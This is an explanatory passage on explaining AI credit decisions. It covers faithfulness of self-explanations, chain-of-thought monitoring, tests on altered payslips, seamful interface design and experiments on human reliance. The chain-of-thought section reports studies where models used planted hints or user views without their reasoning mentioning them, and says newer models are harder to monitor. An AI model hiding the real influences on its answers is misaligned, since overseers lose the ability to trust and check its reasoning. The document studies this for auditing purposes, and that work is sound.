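The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a person with certain characteristics earns more than $50,000, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar person who differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

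gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

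But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A lender could therefore use self-explanations to decide what to investigate across hundreds of payslips. They are much less suitable for a letter to one applicant, because the text doesn't show whether her explanation is one of the misleading ones.

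It helps to ask for an explanation the lender can test immediately, such as an edited payslip that the model would read differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to make small edits to texts such as film reviews so that their own verdicts would flip, then gave them the edited versions to judge. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. When a model was asked to identify its key reasons first, its edits were closer to the ones people would choose but flipped the verdict less often. A lender that adjusts its prompt until the explanations sound right could make them less accurate.

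### Reading the model's working

A model's reasoning text comes before its answer and can influence it, as Hao and colleagues showed, so it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. But customers often cannot see it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that developers may withhold it because competitors could train models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A vendor may supply a summary instead, but the summary can omit an important sentence.

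In early tests of reasoning text, researchers planted an influence and checked whether the text mentioned it. Barez and colleagues describe two of the best known. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints to the answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

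Models could easily use these hints without writing out any reasoning. In August 2025 the evaluation organisation METR published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which tested harder hints, such as an answer hidden in a sum or a brainteaser. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the hint, METR found only three where that reasoning might have both hidden the steps and failed to mention the hint. Even when the reasoning did not acknowledge a hint, another model could usually detect from it that the hint had been used.

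The difficulty of the task therefore matters a lot. Copying one number from a payslip needs hardly any working, so the model's written reasoning may leave out what determined the choice. Working out average outgoings from three months of bank statements takes several steps, so the written reasoning is more likely to show them. But newer models can do more without writing anything down. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning and could do many more tasks with no written reasoning at all. Frontier models are generally becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

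The source of the information also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with questions on topics such as resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. For answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views.

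For every model, the reasoning mentioned the information less often when it came from a tool than when it came from a message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. The reasoning also mentioned raw material less often than a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages. A payslip is raw material, and many systems deliver it through a tool. Opinions are very different from pay figures, but the result is a reason not to assume that the reasoning will mention whatever in a document affected the answer.

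A fuller assessment would need several tests. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which reasoning text can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer the model had already reached | Plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs to write something to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Change or cut the text and see whether the answer gets worse |
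| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the text and see whether the answer gets worse |

The lender needs only ordinary access to plant an influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it, although a summary of the reasoning may omit an influence that the full text mentions. The other two tests require the vendor to let the lender edit the reasoning. No leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests, so the lender probably cannot get those results from the documentation either.

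### Probabilities, citations and changed documents

Some vendors return the probability of each token. If the reader writes 1,900 as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the whole figure is 0.72. A low probability is a reason to check the page, but a high one shows only that the model was likely to write that figure, and it can be just as high for a figure from the wrong line. The probability can also be misleading if the model reasons before it answers, because it depends on the reasoning already written. Once the model has written that the answer is basic pay, it may give 1,900 a probability of 0.99, even if it would have chosen the total in another run.

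A citation to the source passage is more useful to most people, because anyone with the document can check it. Software can confirm that 1,900 appears at the cited place, and a person can check that the line means what the lender needs. But a correct citation does not prove that the model used that passage, since it may have found a matching line after producing the figure. It also does not show what the model overlooked.

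The lender's software reaches the model through an API. With only this access, the lender gets its strongest evidence of what caused an output by changing the document and running the model again. The results apply only to the model version tested and to documents like those in the test.

The same method can test the model's own stated reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes changing the factor that was decisive according to the model's reasoning, then checking whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies.

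### Tracing the misread payslip

Suppose the applicant's payslip lists basic pay of 1,900, a shift allowance of 500 and, in the right-hand column, "Total pmts" of 2,400. The lender's instructions are to return total monthly pay before deductions, but the reader returns 1,900.

The lender first checks the citation, which points to the basic pay line. The figure is on the page, but it is the wrong one. The lender then asks for a reason, and the model's answer is that it left out the allowance because the allowance might be temporary. Staff could easily believe this, since a cautious loan officer might give the same reason.

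The lender next makes four altered copies, each with one change, and runs every version 20 times:

| Version of the payslip | Runs reading 2,400 | Runs reading 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 18 |
| Employer's name changed | 2 | 18 |
| Allowance marked "permanent" | 3 | 17 |
| Total moved directly below basic pay | 4 | 16 |
| "Total pmts" changed to "Total gross pay" | 17 | 3 |

The abbreviation makes by far the largest difference. If the label had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 2 and 17 would occur about three times in a million. A gap as large as the one between 2 and 4 would occur about two times in three even if the position of the total did not matter, so it could easily be chance. A lender that ran each version only once might have concluded that moving the total solved the problem.

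Marking the allowance as permanent hardly changed the result, so the test does not support the model's stated reason. It does not rule that reason out either, because the model may have ignored the word "permanent". If no single change had worked, the lender would have needed to try changes in pairs.

All 100 runs would cost about $2.50 at the prices quoted earlier for a large model. The lender should then test other payslips with the same abbreviation. If the reader misreads 24 of 30 payslips, but only one of the same 30 once the label is spelled out, the fault affects a whole group of applicants, and the lender should search its past refusals for them.

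The letter can be short, because the applicant does not need the experiment:

> We refused your loan because our software recorded your monthly income as 1,900. It used your basic pay and left out your shift allowance. Your payslip shows total pay of 2,400. With that figure you score 605, which is above our pass mark of 600, so we have withdrawn the refusal.

The lender's internal record should include the tests and their limits:

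> Replacing "Total pmts" with "Total gross pay" raised correct readings from 2 in 20 to 17 in 20 on the version in use on 3 March. We do not know why the change had this effect.

Neither text should claim that the software considered the allowance temporary. The record should also mention any update to the model since the refusal.

### Explanations of different quality for different people

A lender that also wants the language model to write its letters would need to check that applicants with the same facts get equally good explanations. Veldanda (2026) tested this in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* with 80 scenarios, 20 of them about credit. Each scenario stated the decision and asked the model to justify it for two people who differed only in a characteristic such as sex, race, age or religion, usually signalled by name. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations.

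The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, but by 13.5 words or less in half the pairs. They also differed in tone, reading level and how confidently they stated their conclusions. Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures. This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the measures don't record which person got the longer or warmer text, so any random variation counts as a disparity. The study does not report a comparison between two people from the same group, which would show how much explanations vary when the group is the same.

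The results that take direction into account are mixed. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslim applicants contained about one and a half fewer distinct points than those for Christian applicants, but that comparison used only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were about two words shorter than those for white people, but the difference was not significant. Only four of the 25 directional comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level, and about one would be expected to be by chance.

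The choice of model seemed to matter more. The average difference in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Veldanda also told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics or treat everyone equally. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading level.

The lender can run a better version of this test on its own letters by generating each letter for several names from each group, then checking whether the letters differ more between groups than within them. It could also avoid most of the problem by writing one approved paragraph for each refusal reason and letting the software fill in only the figures.

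### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. If the lender used one to process applications, it might open the payslip, search for the word "gross", find nothing, take the basic pay figure, compare it with the applicant's bank deposits and enter 1,900 on the form.

A good action log records each of these steps, with the time, the tool used, what the agent sent to the tool and what it returned. It would show that the search failed before the wrong figure appeared. The lender could replay the process from that point with a successful search result. If the agent then enters 2,400 in 18 of 20 runs, the failed search probably led to the error. This works only if the log contains the full content each tool returned, because a web page or account balance may have changed since.

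The log shows what the agent did but not why. Suppose the agent also opened a letter from the employer before entering 1,900. The log does not show whether the letter affected the figure, and the findings of Gema and colleagues suggest that the reasoning text may not mention the letter even if it did. To find out, the lender would have to run the task again without the letter. The log also omits steps the agent could have taken but didn't, such as asking the applicant for another payslip, and anything the vendor's system does without recording it.

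The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as using a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For a lender, the evidence should include the original documents, since a log can be complete and still record a wrong figure at every step. Mistakes are also more likely in long tasks. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time and never corrects an error, it will complete only about 82% of tasks correctly.

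### Extracting facts and letting a readable rule decide

The lender can avoid many of these problems by using the language model only to extract a fixed list of facts, with a source cited for each, and using a readable scorecard to make the decision. The scorecard's points then explain the decision, and staff can check the facts against the documents. Ehsan and Riedl make a similar point about systems built from separate parts. People can inspect what goes into the language model and what comes out, even if nobody can usefully examine its internals.

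This works only if the model just extracts facts. Reporting "monthly income" also requires a judgement about whether an allowance counts, and "regular outgoings" requires even more judgement. The lender should ask for narrower facts and write the judgement into its own rules. For example, the model could list every payment on three bank statements, and a rule could count a payment as regular if it appears in all three months.

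Narrower facts also allow automatic checks. If the reader had to return basic pay, allowances and total pay separately, software could test whether the first two add up to the third. A reading of 1,900, 500 and 1,900 would fail, and the payslip would go to a member of staff.

Some errors will still get through. Punzi and colleagues note that extracting information from CVs remains difficult because they differ in layout, wording and visual elements. Payslips vary in similar ways. If the reader gets each of four facts right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 8% of applications will contain at least one mistake. In those cases, the scorecard will give an exact explanation based on a wrong fact. Mistakes may be more common for people with several jobs or foreign documents, so the lender should measure error rates separately for them.

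Checking every application by hand would remove much of the benefit of buying the reader. The lender might check only refusals. At a minute each, 4,000 refusals would take about 67 hours. But this would miss people whose income the reader overstated, so the lender should check some approvals too, especially those just above the cut-off.

A fixed list of facts also leaves things out. An applicant might attach a letter saying that her income fell for two months while she recovered from surgery. A language model that made the whole decision could take the letter into account, although the lender would struggle to show how. The scorecard has no place for it, so the lender needs a way for the reader to flag such letters and a person to read them.

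## Designing the interface to show the system's limits

A lender has to decide what to show a loan officer who reviews a refusal. The simplest screen would show a score of 580 and a recommendation to refuse. A more useful one might also show where the two bought models tend to go wrong, so that the officer knows when to look further. But a list of every known weakness would be too long to read. Seamful design is an approach to choosing which weaknesses to show and which to hide.

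### From invisible tools to visible seams

The idea comes from ubiquitous computing, which spreads computers through everyday objects and places. Mark Weiser, whose vision shaped the field, wrote that "a good tool is an invisible tool", because it lets people concentrate on their task. Drivers, for example, ignore the 20 to 30 electric motors in a car. Technology companies took this as a call for "seamless" products, whose parts fit together so smoothly that nobody notices the joins.

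Weiser thought they had misunderstood. He argued that making things seamless means making everything the same, and he wanted systems with "beautiful seams". One of his examples was a paint program joined to a text editor. A user could paint over some letters and then search for and replace them as text, because each tool kept its own abilities.

In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), Chalmers and MacColl developed these remarks into a way of designing products. Mobile phones show signal strength, so users can move somewhere with better reception. Phones usually hide when one transmitter hands a call to another, which few people need to know about.

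Chalmers and MacColl had learned this partly from their own mistake. Their system let a visitor to a Glasgow exhibition look around it together with people online. It located the visitor by ultrasound and was wrong by more than 1.8 metres about 5% of the time, yet the shared map showed a precise point. The point sometimes jumped by up to two metres, and the people online could not always tell what the visitor was looking at. A shaded area instead of a point might have helped them more. Chalmers and MacColl were also starting to map estimated signal strength. Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a home Wi-Fi coverage map, which shows people the dead zones to avoid.

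Users can also take advantage of a system's weaknesses in ways its designers didn't plan, which researchers call appropriation. In a street game in Sheffield, three runners with satellite positioning chased 214 online players across a shared map. The satellite positions were wrong by 12 metres on average. By the second day, the runners had learned where reception was good and waited for players to enter those areas. Chalmers, MacColl and Bell note in *Seamful Design* that people also use a poor signal as an excuse to end a call early, sometimes when the signal is strong.

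Some later writers treated seamful and seamless design as rivals. Inman and Ribes rejected this in 2019 because no system reveals everything. As Lincroft and colleagues summarise their argument, designers must always choose what to reveal and conceal. Chalmers and MacColl had warned that appropriation may be a bad idea where the law requires consistency, as it often does in lending.

### A correct explanation of an outdated rule

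*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies seamful design to explainable AI. It defines seams as mismatches between the assumptions people made when they designed and developed an AI system and the reality in which others use it.

The paper's main example is based on real cases that loan officers described. Nadia, a senior loan officer, uses software that rejects a loan application from Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. She checks which facts influenced the result and sees nothing wrong. But the software was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia had known that the software predated the change, she could have asked for a manual review.

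The explanation on Nadia's screen could have been faithful to the model. A feature attribution that gave the number of loans as the reason would have described the model correctly. So would a counterfactual explanation that showed approval with three loans, although Ahmed might then pay off a loan that the rules allowed him to keep.

These methods explain why the model refused him, without examining its assumptions. The seam explains why the model did not allow for the new limit. Testing the model alone would not reveal that its limit was out of date, because someone has to compare that limit with the current rules.

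### Finding seams in the two bought models

Ehsan and colleagues propose a process for finding such mismatches before they cause harm. It starts with a breakdown, meaning something that could go wrong in use. The team should imagine different kinds of user, including inexperienced ones, instead of an expert who does everything as planned. The lender might start with a loan officer letting a wrong refusal stand.

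The team then asks what it could do to make the breakdown happen. Engineers use the same reversal in fields such as nuclear power, because people often find it easier to work out how to cause a failure than to list everything that might go wrong. The team asks the question at each of six stages in the system's life:

| Stage | What could cause a wrong refusal |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | The score vendor's past loans all lasted five years or less |
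| Training | The language model learned mostly from ordinary text, not payslips |
| Testing | The document vendor tested only files with one payslip each |
| Inputs in use | The reader copies the start date on a payslip, which may not be when the applicant joined |
| Use of outputs | A new loan officer thinks a score of 598 proves that the applicant cannot repay |
| Updates | Officers follow advice written for an older version of the score |

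Next, the team describes each seam as a difference between what the designers expected and what happens. Finally, it decides which seams to show by asking whether the information would help the officer take a sensible action, give her grounds to contest the output, or help her adapt the system to a use its designers did not plan. If it would do none of these, the team can leave the seam off the screen.

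Here are four of the lender's seams after this process:

| Expectation | Reality | What the officer can do | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start date on a payslip is when the applicant joined the employer | After a takeover, some employers print the date of the takeover | Ask for an older payslip, correct the date and rescore | Show: act, contest |
| Each file contains one payslip | People with two jobs often scan both payslips into one file, and the reader returns only the first figure | Split the file, read each payslip separately and add the figures | Show: act, adapt |
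| No loan lasts more than five years | The lender now offers seven-year loans with lower monthly payments | Check affordability using the real payment and ask for a manual review | Show: act, contest |
| The language model will read ordinary text | The lender uses it to read payslips | Nothing specific | Hide |

The start-date seam lies between the two vendors' products. The reader copies the date correctly, and the score correctly uses the number it receives, so neither vendor has much reason to look for a fault. The lender, which joined the products together, is best placed to notice one. Vertesi's *Seamful Spaces* draws on six years of fieldwork with two scientific teams to show how people work creatively across the seams between mismatched systems. A loan officer who asks for an older payslip does this on a small scale.

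The mismatch in loan length needs more judgement. Before interest, a loan of 12,000 costs 200 a month over five years and about 143 over seven, so a score based on shorter loans may underestimate what an applicant can afford. But a longer loan also leaves more time for something to go wrong, so the mismatch justifies a manual review, not automatic approval.

The lender rejects the last seam because it gives officers no way to tell which payslips to doubt, but the seam still belongs in the validator's file. The lender can address the remaining two causes without adding anything to the screen, by training new officers and removing old advice whenever the score changes.

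Adapting the system carries the most legal risk. One loan officer in the researchers' study suggested that if hiding race from a model had skewed its decisions, staff could "fiddle with the input to produce fairer decisions". At a real lender, that would put false facts in the applicant's file and could lead staff to treat people in the same position differently. The officer should correct a figure only when she has evidence for it, and should record any other disagreement as an override. The lender also needs to write down which adaptations it allows, such as splitting the file of an applicant with two jobs, so that staff treat all such applicants the same way.

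### Putting a seam on the screen

Ehsan and colleagues place the chosen seams on a card that designers can build into the interface. They told participants to think of it as expensive space, where each seam had to earn its place. The lender's card for a suspicious start date might read:

> The software recorded two months in the current job, using the start date on the payslip. If the employer was taken over, this may be the takeover date. If the applicant has worked there longer, ask for an older payslip, correct the date and rescore.

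The software could show this only when the recorded time in the job is under a year. An officer reviewing someone with ten years in the same job does not need it.

The lender also has to decide how to display a figure that may be wrong. Chalmers and MacColl list four policies for presenting uncertain information. Suppose the document reader gives a 55% probability that monthly income is 1,900 and a 44% probability that it is 2,400:

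| Policy | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic: show only what is known to be correct | No income until someone has checked the payslip |
| Optimistic: show everything as if it were correct | 1,900 |
| Cautious: show the uncertainty | 1,900, marked as doubtful, with 2,400 as the alternative |
| Opportunistic: make use of the uncertainty | Both figures with neither selected, so that she has to stop and choose |

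The optimistic display is the quickest to read but the most dangerous here, because the choice between the figures could decide whether the applicant gets the loan. A cautious display would be enough if both figures led to the same decision. If they don't, the lender could require the officer to open the payslip and choose between them.

People in the study also wanted to know how many decisions each seam affected. The lender can estimate this from past cases. If correcting start dates would reverse 6 of 500 refusals and splitting double payslips would reverse 20, the payslips deserve attention first. These figures would also help the lender decide whether a card is worth an officer's time.

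Ehsan and Riedl suggest that the interface also show what colleagues did with the system's outputs, when and why, which they call social transparency. In their example, a salesman follows an AI system's suggested price and loses the customer. He might have acted differently if he had known that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected its suggestions. A lender could tell an officer that colleagues had corrected the start date in 14 of the last 20 cases like this one. The lender could do this without the vendor's help, although officers might copy their colleagues instead of checking the document.

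### What the study tested

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, including data scientists, designers, product managers, researchers and five loan officers. They chose the participants from 258 people who signed up, favoring those who described their work in detail. Only one participant already knew anything about seamful design. In video sessions that averaged 65 minutes, participants learned about Nadia and Ahmed, worked through the process and discussed how it might apply to their own products.

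Together they produced 85 seams and selected 47 to show. Thirty-five of the 47 came from the three stages after deployment: inputs, use of outputs, and updates. One loan officer pointed out that reports from different credit bureaus may conflict. Another noted that updating a model does not guarantee that it complies with current policies.

Of the 47 seams, 35 came from deployment, well above the 24 or so expected if participants had spread them evenly across the six stages. But the researchers had supplied sample seams and a story about an officer using finished software, and both may have directed attention to deployment. The figure therefore does not show where most problems in real lending systems begin.

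Every participant also found an example from their own field. One described a cancer-treatment model trained on North American data. In South Asia, where power cuts interrupt treatment, doctors often give fewer, larger doses of radiation. Knowing where the data came from could help these doctors adapt the model's recommendations or resist pressure to accept them.

This is good evidence that people can learn the process in about an hour, but much weaker evidence that the process improves lending. Nobody used a live system, and the researchers did not check whether the seams existed in any real product, compare the process with another method, or measure whether seeing a seam changed anyone's real decisions. They describe their findings as "formative rather than evaluative". A lender that adopts the method would have to run its own experiment to find out whether the cards improve officers'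 decisions.

### Seams that only the vendor knows about

Developers who follow the process identify the assumptions they made. The lender built neither model, so it has to reconstruct those assumptions from tests, documents and questions.

| Stage | What the lender can find alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | How its own customers and loans are changing | Which borrowers, loans and years the data covered |
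| Training | Little, beyond patterns in the outputs | What the model learned to predict |
| Testing | How the product handles the lender's own documents | Which documents and customers the vendor tested |
| Inputs in use | Most misreadings and mismatched fields | Exact definitions of the fields |
| Use of outputs | How officers interpret scores and override them | The use the vendor had in mind |
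| Updates | Changes to its own rules and loans | Changes to the model |

The lender could find the start-date and double-payslip seams on its own by comparing documents with the extracted figures. For the loan-length seam, it could see that the score's input form has no field for loan length, but only the vendor could confirm which loans the model was trained on. If most useful seams come from deployment, as the study tentatively suggests, a deployer can do a lot before its vendor cooperates.

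One participant called companies' limitations documents an "inexpensive yet rich source of seams", but a vendor's warning that "accuracy may vary with image quality" is too vague to help an officer decide which files to check. The lender could test the document reader and write a more specific warning: the vendor expected clear scans, but a third of applicants send phone photographs, and the reader misreads 9% of those compared with 2% of scans.

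Vendors have reasons not to show these problems. The study opens with a financial technology executive who promised that the product was so easy that "you won't even have to think about it". A vendor that admits to more problems than its competitors may look worse, even if its product is better. A written account of a known fault could also help a customer who later sues. Even the mobile phones in Chalmers and MacColl's paper could display their current transmitter only "if the service provider permits".

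Vendors can also profit from what an interface hides. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026) considers conversational navigation systems that could send pedestrians past sponsored places while praising the route's atmosphere. It proposes that these systems disclose the sponsorship when they explain the route. A document vendor that charged extra for human checks would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would earn more by marking more readings as doubtful. The lender should ask how its vendors are paid for each kind of result. It also needs the contractual right to show its staff known limitations, since a warning that only the purchasing department can read will not help a loan officer.

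The lender may be reluctant too. Participants expected product teams to disagree with ethics teams about what to reveal, and recommended that the two teams agree on their goals before choosing any seams. The manager responsible for fast decisions may not want a card that sends 20 more refusals a day to manual review. If the lender records why it rejected each seam, an auditor can later see whether it did so because officers couldn't act on the seam or because the seam was inconvenient.

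The loan officer is the one who uses the system, so applicants also depend on this choice. Georgia Tech's *New Strategic Design Approach Focuses on Turning AI Mistakes into User Benefits* argues that loan applicants should be able to contest decisions on the basis of known problems. They can do so only if the lender tells them about those problems. If the applicant's short time in a job contributed to a refusal, the letter could say that the software took the start date from the payslip and ask the applicant to correct it if it is wrong.

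### Too many warnings, and too few repairs

Showing more information can make a system harder to use. *Sensible AI* (2022) recommends seamful design to slow down automatic judgements, for example by showing a doctor similar cases with different diagnoses, but warns against overloading people with features and information. Participants in the lending study called this "seam bloat" and thought the final selection step helped prevent it.

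There is some evidence that people ignore explanations they have no immediate use for. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) gave 18 people a smart heating system for seven weeks and let them see how its simple model worked. The researchers also simulated attacks on the system. Participants engaged little with the explanations, although some used them to diagnose problems. Participants also seemed to understand the system better than people in earlier work had. Loan officers have stronger reasons to pay attention than people heating their homes, but they also have many more decisions to make.

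The selection step limits how many seams reach the interface, and the lender can reduce the number further by showing each seam only on the cases it applies to. An officer who reviews 40 refusals a day, with five cards on each, would see 200 cards. If each card appeared only on the 5% of cases it applied to, she would see about ten.

More seriously, a warning can shift blame to the person who receives it. Suppose the instruction on the card is to ask for an older payslip, but the officer's manager allows her four minutes per file. She will probably skip the check, and if the refusal is wrong, the record will show that she ignored a warning. The vendor could use the same card to argue that the lender accepted the risk.

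The process offers a partial defence, because it traces every seam to a stage in the system's life. A data scientist who worked on lending said this helps with accountability because "we know who is responsible for what". The lender can build on this by naming someone responsible for each seam and giving officers enough time and authority to act. The lender remains accountable to the applicant, whatever the card tells the officer. If officers skip a card in 80% of cases, the lender should first ask whether the card is unclear or the workload too high.

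Showing a seam can also become an excuse for not repairing it. Ehsan and colleagues expect teams to fix, or "neutralize", many of the problems they find and to show users the ones that remain. In their loan case, a team could easily stop too early and show users a problem it could have handled itself. The bank could have known about the 2021 rules without the vendor's help, and it could have automatically sent every refused applicant with four or five loans for manual review while it waited for an update. A card would depend on Nadia noticing the problem every time.

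The same applies to the payslips labelled "Total pmts", where an automatic check of the sums would be better than asking officers to remember the abbreviation. Cards are better when a case needs human judgement, or while the lender waits for a repair. Ehsan and colleagues point out that regulation can prevent developers from updating a model quickly. Each card should therefore have a repair date, and if the card is still on the screen a year later, someone should have to explain why.

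### Taking the idea inside the model

By April 2024, Ehsan was working with cybersecurity, healthcare and sales companies that were adopting the process, according to a Georgia Tech announcement. The announcement includes no results from these companies. Other researchers have since applied seamful design to disagreements between AI components and to the internal workings of language models.

*MIRAGE* (2026) helps people explore paintings that contain several figures. It shows them when its geometric estimate of a figure's pose conflicts with its interpretation of the scene. Participants generally did not see these conflicts as mere technical failures, which suggests that a system can show such conflicts without people dismissing it. But guidance about what to look at can also bias what people see. A loan officer also needs to resolve a conflict, not just reflect on it, because a payslip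 usually has one correct total, while art allows several reasonable interpretations.

*Drag or Traction* (2026) goes further by making AI-generated design ideas less finished, so that designers work on them instead of accepting them. This might help with design, but figures in lending have to be accurate, so the lender should slow officers down only where it has a real reason for doubt.

Lincroft and colleagues applied the idea inside language models with PatchLens, their browser-based tool for activation patching. A language model computes a prediction at every position in the prompt and runs again for each new piece of text, but a chatbot presents its reply as one finished piece. The researchers treat this mismatch as a seam. PatchLens shows the model's internal states as readable words, and users patch by dragging one of these states from one prompt into another.

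The design follows earlier advice that a visible mechanism should be robust, simple and easy to manipulate. It encouraged people to experiment. In the test with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used PatchLens wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used an existing visual guide. Part of this gap may be because the guide opens with a working example, while PatchLens shows nothing until it has a prompt. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort.

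They rated their own understanding about as highly as the other group did, but averaged 7.4 correct answers out of 13 compared with the other group's 8.7, a difference that could be due to chance. A lender that tests its cards should therefore check what officers do with them, as well as whether officers like them or feel well informed.

PatchLens works only with open-weight models, so the lender could not use it on the closed document reader. If the lender later ran an open model, the tool might help staff understand how such models produce text. Staff would still need to compare the model's readings with the documents to find out which payslips to doubt.

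## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

Attributions and warning cards take up an officer's time, so the lender should find out whether they lead to better decisions. In several of the many experiments on this question, explanations made people more willing to follow an AI system's advice without helping them notice when it was wrong.

### What to measure

The lender needs to measure both over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that its officers accept, and under-reliance, the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Neither figure is enough alone, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would have no over-reliance.

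These figures do not show whether the software changed anyone's mind, since an officer who accepts a correct refusal might have refused anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. This design allows two more measures. Suppose an officer starts out wrong on ten files where the software is right, and switches to the right answer on six. Her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she starts out right on eight files where the software is wrong, and keeps her answer on six, her relative self-reliance is 75%. But deciding first can make people more careful, so a lender whose officers normally see the score straight away should test them that way.

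The lender should measure whether applicants can find a wrong fact in a refusal letter and say what to do about it. It should also measure how many wrong refusals are corrected after a complaint. Suppose 60% of wrongly refused applicants notice the error, half of those complain, and staff correct the decision in 80% of those complaints. Then only 24% of wrongly refused applicants get the right decision (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). In that case, making it easier to complain would help more than retraining the staff who handle complaints.

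Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing whether it helps them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. For example, *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi and Solaiman, 2026) asked 60 people about a proposed tool for analysing patients' reviews of doctors. About 82% said explanations would increase their trust, although 85% had never used a similar tool. This shows that people want explanations, but not that explanations would help them catch a wrong summary.

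High trust can even be a bad sign. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients with an AI's help, people who reported more trust were more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers about which ingredient to replace, but no more likely to accept its correct ones.

### Explanations that did not improve decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, some people saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. In each group, some could see the model's formula and the rest saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, both models predicted the same prices.

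People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. The lender still needs a readable scorecard to write accurate letters, but showing officers all its points may not help them catch errors.

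Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone. They therefore recruited 1,626 people and used an AI about as accurate as those people. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different.

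That average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the highlights helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to see.

The experiment closest to the lender's letters comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants and to accept or challenge each decision. Three decisions were wrongful refusals. One relied on a debt collection account the applicant never had. In the other two, the data were right but the algorithm relied too much on one fact or ignored an important one, such as an income of £280,000.

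Each participant saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations. The first listed all the available data but not how the algorithm used them. The other three listed only the facts the algorithm used and how much each one mattered.

| Result | All available data | Facts used | Facts used, with averages and sources | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
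| Challenged reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the ignored fact | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

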